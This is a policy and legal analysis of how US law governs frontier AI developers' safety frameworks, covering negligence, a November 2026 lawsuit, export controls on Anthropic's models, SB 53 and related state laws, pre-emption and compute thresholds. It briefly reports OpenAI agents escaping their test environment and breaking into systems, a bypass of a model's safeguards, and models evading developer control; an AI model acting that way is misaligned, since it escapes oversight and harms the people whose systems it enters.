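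In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the size of the loss, a defendant who omits the precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose that testing a model costs $5 million and would prevent an accident costing $1 billion. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million and the developer should pay for the test. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is only $1 million and the formula does not require the test. The formula identifies what a court should weigh, but it does not settle whether a developer was negligent, because experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by far more than a factor of ten.

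### What rivals' frameworks would prove

Other companies' safety frameworks could help a claimant in court because they show that developers knew about a risk and considered certain precautions practical. Courts generally treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence.

But the claimant would have to point to a precaution the developer failed to take, as the barge and cargo owners pointed to the missing radios, because failing to publish a document does not injure anyone. Testing for dangerous abilities before release is a strong candidate, because it is common among leading developers and DeepSeek now promises to do it even for weights it will give away. A duty to pause development would be much harder to establish, since four of the leading companies have weakened their own pledges.

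The developer could reply that a framework records what a company intends to do, which may differ from what it does. When Wang and colleagues checked companies against their promises to the White House, they could confirm only about half of the promised conduct. Courts are also wary of treating a company's internal rules as the legal standard, because that would penalise firms that set themselves stricter rules than the law requires. A developer of a much weaker model could also say that the leaders' precautions address abilities its model doesn't have.

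Using frameworks as evidence would also give the leading companies some influence over the standard of care for everyone, including themselves, and so a reason to promise less. *The T.J. Hooper* limits this risk, because a court can still find that the whole industry did too little.

### From carelessness to compensation

The court in *The T.J. Hooper* could tell what a radio would have changed, because other tugs had heard the forecasts and taken shelter. In a case about AI, the claimant would have to show that a proper test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have held the model back or made it safer. The developer could still answer that the attacker would have found the same help elsewhere. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic similarly argued about Claude Fable 5 that other public models could find the same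 software flaws without any bypass of their safeguards. Because several open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, this defence will often be plausible.

A claimant may be unable to identify the model an attacker used, because running downloaded weights on a private computer leaves no record on the developer's servers. A developer with no framework has also published less for a claimant to cite. Lawyers can obtain internal documents through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in American lawsuits, but the case may fail before discovery begins. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which many cyberattacks cause.

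Above all, compensation comes after the injury. The prospect of paying can make a company careful, but only up to the amount it could pay. A start-up with few assets has little to lose from a judgment for billions of dollars. Even the largest developers might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

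### The lawsuit of November 2026

The four non-profits behind that complaint want a court to act before a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026 they filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes the former xAI. They ask the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

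California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and plaintiffs can use it to enforce duties that come from other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that equals people at most mental tasks (artificial general intelligence) or far surpasses them (superintelligence);
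- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control.

The plaintiffs also argue this conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety. Courts can order a defendant to stop a nuisance, so this theory fits a future danger better than a claim for damages does.

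The plaintiffs rely on recent incidents and on statements by the companies' leaders. The complaint opens with the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July, then describes an intrusion into an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

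As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. The case faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. No statute expressly forbids building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs depend heavily on the nuisance argument to challenge that practice. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry that the state legislature chose to regulate mainly through disclosure. The claims about hacking seem stronger, because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal and some of it has already happened.

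The five defendants are the companies whose frameworks the Future of Life Institute's reviewers read in July 2026. No developer without a framework is a defendant. The five are larger and closer to the frontier, which is reason enough to sue them first, but they have also talked more openly about the dangers, which gave the plaintiffs more to quote.

Public officials have also sued. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. The filing may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI was also dealing with its agents' break-ins. Eight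 more states sued OpenAI in October.

General law can also discourage caution. An antitrust lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone, the obvious remedy is an agreement among competitors, but such agreements are suspect under antitrust law.

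### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The strongest intervention so far under general law came from the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, it sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or its sibling Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

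The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now requires a licence. It did not need to find that Anthropic had broken a promise or a safety statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the order to Anthropic the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

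The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues in the government's favour that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, it is prudent to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

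It is doubtful that Commerce had the power to do this. A customer who sends a prompt to a model receives an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the existing law did not cover it. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied its order to foreigners of every nationality.

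The government could argue that access amounts to export because a rival can train its own model on many of the original model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it.

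Other objections concern the way Commerce used its power. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the department for publishing no criteria, giving no notice and taking no action against other models on which the same bypass worked. Some observers suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but says it should do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

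No court settled the matter. On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had challenged the order, dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could therefore try the same approach again, and a company receiving such a letter would still have to decide within hours whether to comply.

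An American developer with no framework could receive such a letter as easily as Anthropic did. The power to send one is less useful against a model whose weights are already public, because the export regulations exempt widely available software. The letter also would not specify what the developer should test for or how safe its model must be. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

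## Laws that require large developers to write a safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is a safety law for frontier models that took effect on 1 January 2026. It removes the legal advantage that large developers had if they published no safety framework, much as California did in 2003 when it required commercial websites to post a privacy policy. SB 53 was already in force when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but it gives no official the power to switch off a model. New York and Illinois have passed close copies, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

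### What the framework must contain

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Such a developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, even when no one suffers harm, whereas in 2025 it would have broken only a promise.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

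1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
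6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires the developer to publish the framework itself. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. DeepSeek's twelve-page summary of an internal policy would probably not meet the publication requirement if the law applied to DeepSeek.

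The statutory definition of catastrophic risk limits what a framework has to cover. All three states count only harm that a frontier model contributes to in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
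- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Ordinary criminal hacking with an AI tool does not clearly fit any of these. When Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 build exploits for Firefox, people directed the work. If a criminal did the same and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because a human oversaw it. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without explaining how it stops hackers from using its model, though most published frameworks deal with cyberattacks.

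A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it may conclude that nothing needs to change. It can make a material change without anyone's approval, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, the statute would let a company weaken its framework, launch a model under the weaker version the next day and tell the public up to 30 days after the change. California's attorney general could argue that the company had to comply with the published version until it published the new one, but the statute does not settle the point.

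### Launch reports, false statements and smaller developers

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report no later than the launch of each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

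A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow the framework for that model. It can put this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says that an earlier version of the bill would have made those internal-use assessments public.

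A frontier developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue needs no framework and no summaries of risk assessments. It must still publish the seven facts and report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. None of the seven facts shows whether anyone tested the model for danger. The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. A plaintiff might sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, but it is uncertain whether that would work here.

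SB 53's rule on false statements fills a gap in consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission would have to show that a developer's safety promise mattered to consumers, while California's attorney general only has to show that a statement about catastrophic risk, or about how the developer manages it, was materially false or misleading. The rule also covers a large developer's statements about whether it follows its framework. It is more lenient than federal law in one respect, because it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, whereas a company can violate the FTC Act without meaning to mislead anyone.

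### What New York and Illinois change

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also points to pressure from the technology industry. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 nearly clause by clause.

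Governor JB Pritzker signed the third of these laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. It repeats the ten matters, the transparency report and the ban on false statements from the other two laws. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond those laws.

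| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Depth required | How the developer "approaches" each matter | "In detail", how it "handles" each matter | Same as California |
| Risk summaries at launch | Any format | Any format | Machine-readable |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
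| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Power to add publication duties by regulation | None | Yes | None |

New York's two changes of wording could matter more than they seem to. A developer can describe how it "approaches" outside testing in one vague sentence, but it would have trouble calling that sentence detailed. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can also write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. Its rules could define "in detail", but it has no clear authority to tell a developer which tests to run or where to set a threshold.

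In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the running costs. This is the closest the three laws come to requiring a licence. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and nothing about safety, so a developer with a dangerous model can still file one.

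### A worked example

Suppose a company has had $600 million in annual revenue since 2025 and has no safety framework. It finished training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the end of 2025 and offers it in all three states. The company is a large frontier developer in each state because its model is above the 10^26 FLOP threshold and its revenue is above $500 million.

| State | Duty | First breach |
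|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a framework | 1 January 2026 |
| California | Publish a transparency report with risk summaries | First launch without one, from 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Publish and follow a detailed framework | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Publish a transparency report with risk summaries | First launch without one, from 1 January 2027 |
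| Illinois | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Publish a transparency report with risk summaries | First launch without one, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Publish and follow a framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | Hire an independent auditor | During 2028 |

By early December 2026, the company has been in breach of California law for eleven months, because it must publish a framework whether or not it launches a model. The transparency report is required only with a launch, so if the company released its model in 2025 and has not substantially modified it, it does not yet have to publish one.

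SB 53 has no grace period. If the company's annual revenue had passed $500 million for the first time in 2026, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027 and would need a framework for California and New York that day, possibly before its 2026 accounts were final. Illinois allows more time for its audit, which a developer doesn't have to arrange until 90 days after it first qualifies.

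The staggered dates in Illinois leave it unclear what a large developer must report in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties, and the statute applies that date only to those duties, so the transparency report seems to be due from 2027. But a large developer's report must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028. A company that has written a framework for California can summarise the assessments it made under that one. The company in the example could argue that it has nothing to summarise, and under Illinois law alone it might be right.

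A company that wrote a thorough framework to comply with California's law by January 2026 could use the same document in New York and Illinois. It would then have to do little else in those states beyond the filings and, in Illinois, the audit.

A company with the same model but $400 million in revenue would not have to write a safety framework anywhere. It would first break the law if it launched a new frontier model without publishing the seven facts, or failed to report a critical safety incident.

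### Whether a thin framework complies

Under all of these laws, the company rather than the state writes the safety standard, and the state can punish the company for not following it. The California Assembly committee's analysis states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that never uses outside evaluators could comply by writing that it never uses them.

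In a minimal framework, a company might state that it regards a model as dangerous if the model can plan and carry out a biological attack without human help, that it will consider test results before a launch, and that it will consult outside experts when it thinks this useful. A dozen more sentences like these could touch on all ten matters while committing the company to almost nothing.

SB 53's ten matters cover five of METR's nine common elements of published safety policies: capability thresholds, safeguards, security of weights, accountability and updating. SB 53 does not expressly require a timetable for evaluations, full elicitation, conditions for halting deployment, or conditions for halting development. These four include the commitments most likely to delay a launch. The fourth matter comes closest to covering them, because it requires a developer to describe how it reviews its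 assessments when it decides whether to deploy. The developer may still deploy after reviewing alarming results, unless its own framework rules that out.

xAI's framework is a useful test. SB 53 requires none of the three elements that METR found missing from it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers made a more serious complaint in legal terms, that nobody at xAI had the authority to act on the thresholds, because a framework must describe governance practices that ensure it works in practice. An attorney general who wanted to challenge a thin framework would do well to start there.

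The attorney general would have two further arguments against an empty document. First, SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a statement of good intentions contains no protocols. Second, the penalty clause covers a failure to publish a "compliant" document, which implies that a published document can be noncompliant. Both arguments would probably succeed against a framework of three sentences, but they are much less likely to succeed against a long one full of "may" and "where appropriate".

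The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises to run a particular test within 30 days can be fined if it takes 40, but it is hard to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing". Under consumer law, companies already took less legal risk by making vague promises than precise ones, and the least by publishing nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, but they still have an incentive to keep it vague. That incentive may be stronger now, since the attorney general can bring a case without a misled consumer.

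A developer can also limit its legal exposure by keeping its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the law requires, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework. SB 53 lets the attorney general enforce the frontier AI framework, but not every safety document a company publishes. A developer can therefore put its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy without SB 53 requiring it to keep them, although the policy still may not contain materially false statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

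There is still a reasonable case for requiring publication without prescribing tests. Nobody in 2025 could have written a list of tests into a statute and relied on it to suit the models of 2027. Publication lets outsiders compare companies, as METR and the Future of Life Institute do, and it puts changes on the record. The Assembly committee relied on the working group that advised Governor Newsom, which drew a parallel with tobacco companies that knew smoking caused cancer and hid it. Disclosure would have helped a great deal there because the companies had the evidence. It helps less with a developer that has not looked for the danger, since SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

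To meet opponents' objections, SB 53's sponsors dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it in September 2025.

### Whether the laws produced any new frameworks

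There is no well-documented case so far of a company that had no framework at the end of 2025 and published one soon afterwards because SB 53 required it. Such a case would be the clearest sign that the law had reached a developer without a framework. The five frameworks that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers read in July 2026 all came from companies that METR had already counted as having one in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Four companies in the July Index still had no framework five months after the law took effect.

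This is weaker evidence against the law than it looks, because SB 53 could only have this effect on a company that was over both thresholds and had published nothing, and there may have been hardly any. The California and New York statutes both include a finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. The legislators' complaint was that the reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are start-ups that may earn too little to count as large frontier developers. Whether SB 53 covers Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral depends on how much computing power they use in training and on how far California's law applies abroad. METR and the institute also follow limited lists of companies, so both could have missed a less prominent firm's first framework.

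DeepSeek is the only known newcomer. It published its policy summary four weeks before the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the laws prompted it. Its tiers do not use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, which a company writing for American regulators would have had good reason to adopt, as Anthropic did.

There is better evidence that companies revised existing documents. The five companies whose frameworks the institute's reviewers read had all published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, though some of those deadlines were European. Anthropic's compliance framework is the strongest single case, but Anthropic had a published framework from 2023, so the law changed the framework's content rather than prompting the company to write its first one.

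SB 53 may have had effects that do not appear in this kind of count. It stops large developers from taking down their frameworks, which any company was free to do in 2025. It also requires a growing start-up to publish a framework by the 1 January after its revenue passes $500 million. So among developers with no published framework, the law may mostly affect those that are still small, provided the state laws last until they pass that threshold.

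### The attempt to replace state law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Opponents of state AI laws have tried three approaches in eighteen months.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Supporters cut the ban to five years to seek a compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, aimed to limit state regulation of AI. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

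The third approach offers federal duties in exchange for displacing the state ones. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and finds that it copies most of their structure. Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework, review it every year and publish material changes within 30 days. Frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report at each launch. The main differences are these:

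- Only companies with more than $50 million in revenue would count as frontier developers at all, whereas the state laws set no minimum for the lighter duties.
- Every six months, a large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence. It would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which no state auditor has to do.
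- Each day of a violation would count separately, at up to $1 million a day.
- Large developers would not have to file the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require.

The clause would bar states for three years from adopting, keeping in effect or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still apply general laws, such as those on negligence and consumer deception, and regulate how companies offer and use AI after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most, but it would not necessarily block every part of them. It would almost certainly block the duty to write a framework, because that duty governs development. A state could argue that the duty to publish a transparency report regulates deployment, because the report is due when a developer deploys a model, and courts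 would have to decide where development ends.

### The arguments over pre-emption

Supporters of the draft Great American AI Act argue that one national rule is better than many state rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would hold American companies back against China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

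The argument for pre-emption is weaker for safety frameworks than for AI law in general. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three frontier statutes "substantially harmonized" and concludes that they already form a de facto national standard. A company can write one framework for all three states. The remaining differences, such as filing dates and the Illinois audit, add expense but do not impose conflicting requirements. The argument would be stronger if more states passed conflicting laws, or if New York's new office wrote demanding rules of its own.

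The federal draft's opponents have little in common. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, although three Democrats had put their names to it, and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Pritzker defended the state laws as a response to inaction in Washington, telling reporters at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News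 Illinois.

Obernolte and Trahan then took the frontier-model part out of the draft and introduced it separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would go further than any state in one respect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so a developer could no longer rely entirely on a standard it had written for itself.

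The new bill also changes the pre-emption clause, but how far is unclear. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" from states on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, also says it would take precedence over new state laws. That might leave SB 53 in force. But Trahan's office also says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which already exist. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

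### What would remain if the state laws fell first

If a court struck down the state laws, or Congress banned them without imposing federal duties, as it nearly did in 2025, no American law would require any developer to publish a safety framework. Developers could take down the frameworks they have already published. Consumer-protection and negligence law would still apply, but both are weak against a company that has made no promises, so publishing nothing would again be the safest legal position. European law would be unaffected.

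A federal replacement could also leave a gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and displaced the state duties at once, no framework would be due under American law until 1 July 2028. The ban in the June draft would at least expire after three years. State laws that their legislatures had not repealed would probably then become enforceable again.

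The June draft would cover the company in the worked example, because its revenue is above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act might not treat it as a large frontier developer, because that requires spending at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. If the company had spent $250 million a year, its total would be $750 million, so it would need a transparency report at each launch but not a framework. If the bill had displaced SB 53, California could no longer require a framework either.

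## Who is covered: thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act might treat the company in the worked example differently because they have different triggers. A trigger is a fact that places a company under a duty, and it usually includes a number, called the threshold.

A deception claim requires a statement by the developer, and a pledge applies only to developers that sign it. To cover a developer that has published nothing, a law has to rely on facts that don't depend on what the company says or signs, such as the size of its training runs or its revenue.

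A company is usually the first to decide whether the law applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York City law as a warning. It required audits of hiring algorithms but left employers to judge whether their software was covered. Very few published an audit, and outsiders could not tell which of the others were breaking the law.

### Which facts a law can use

AI laws most often use the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide who is covered. They can also set thresholds for the model's capability, measured by tests such as finding flaws in software, or for the company's revenue and research spending. Another option is the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but the number of users is a poor guide to the risk that one of them builds a weapon.

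Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. If they want to spare start-ups, they can use revenue or head count. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should look at test results for that ability. Lawmakers then have three practical matters to check: when the developer will know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. The four main triggers compare as follows:

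| Trigger | When the developer knows | Ease of measurement | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from its own plans | Good, with disputes about what to count | Possible for whoever runs the data centre |
| Revenue | At the end of the accounting year | Good | Easy for listed companies, hard for private ones |
| Research spending | During the year | Fair, with disputes about what counts as AI research | Hard without access to the accounts |
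| Measured capability | After training and testing | Poor, because experts disagree about tests | Possible for anyone with access to the model |

Capability is the measure most closely tied to danger, but it is also the last one a developer learns. A rule about protecting a model during training cannot depend on a test that the developer runs afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to investigate their own models. A developer without a framework could avoid the rule by running no tests, because it would then have no result above the threshold.

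A government could run the tests itself, but it would first have to choose which companies to test, probably by a cruder measure such as training compute.

### How to estimate training compute

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model reads. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

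The word "active" matters because many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, uses all its parameters for every token. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for it, which matches Epoch AI's figure in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Z.ai published the numbers needed to apply the formula to GLM-5, which it released in February 2026.

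| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% | 7% |

Both Chinese models are below the European threshold of 10^25 and far below the state laws' threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with the same number of active parameters, Z.ai would have had to train GLM-5 on more than 400 trillion tokens, almost fifteen times as many as it used.

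A newer model can also need less compute than the one it replaces. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4, from January 2024, took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. GLM-5 is far more capable, but by the formula it took little more than half as much. A law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover GLM-4 but not GLM-5. Z.ai might still count as a covered company, because laws like SB 53 apply to anyone who "has trained" a model above the threshold, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for GLM-5.

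The formula needs two numbers that many developers keep secret, so outsiders have to infer compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

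### Why compute has become a weaker guide

The case for compute thresholds was strong when lawmakers first adopted them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that training a given type of model with more compute reliably made it more capable. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold excluded small developers without a separate exemption. Caputo (2025) adds that officials could watch who was acquiring the necessary resources and predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

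All this assumed that developers would keep improving models mainly through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Four other techniques now contribute much of the improvement.

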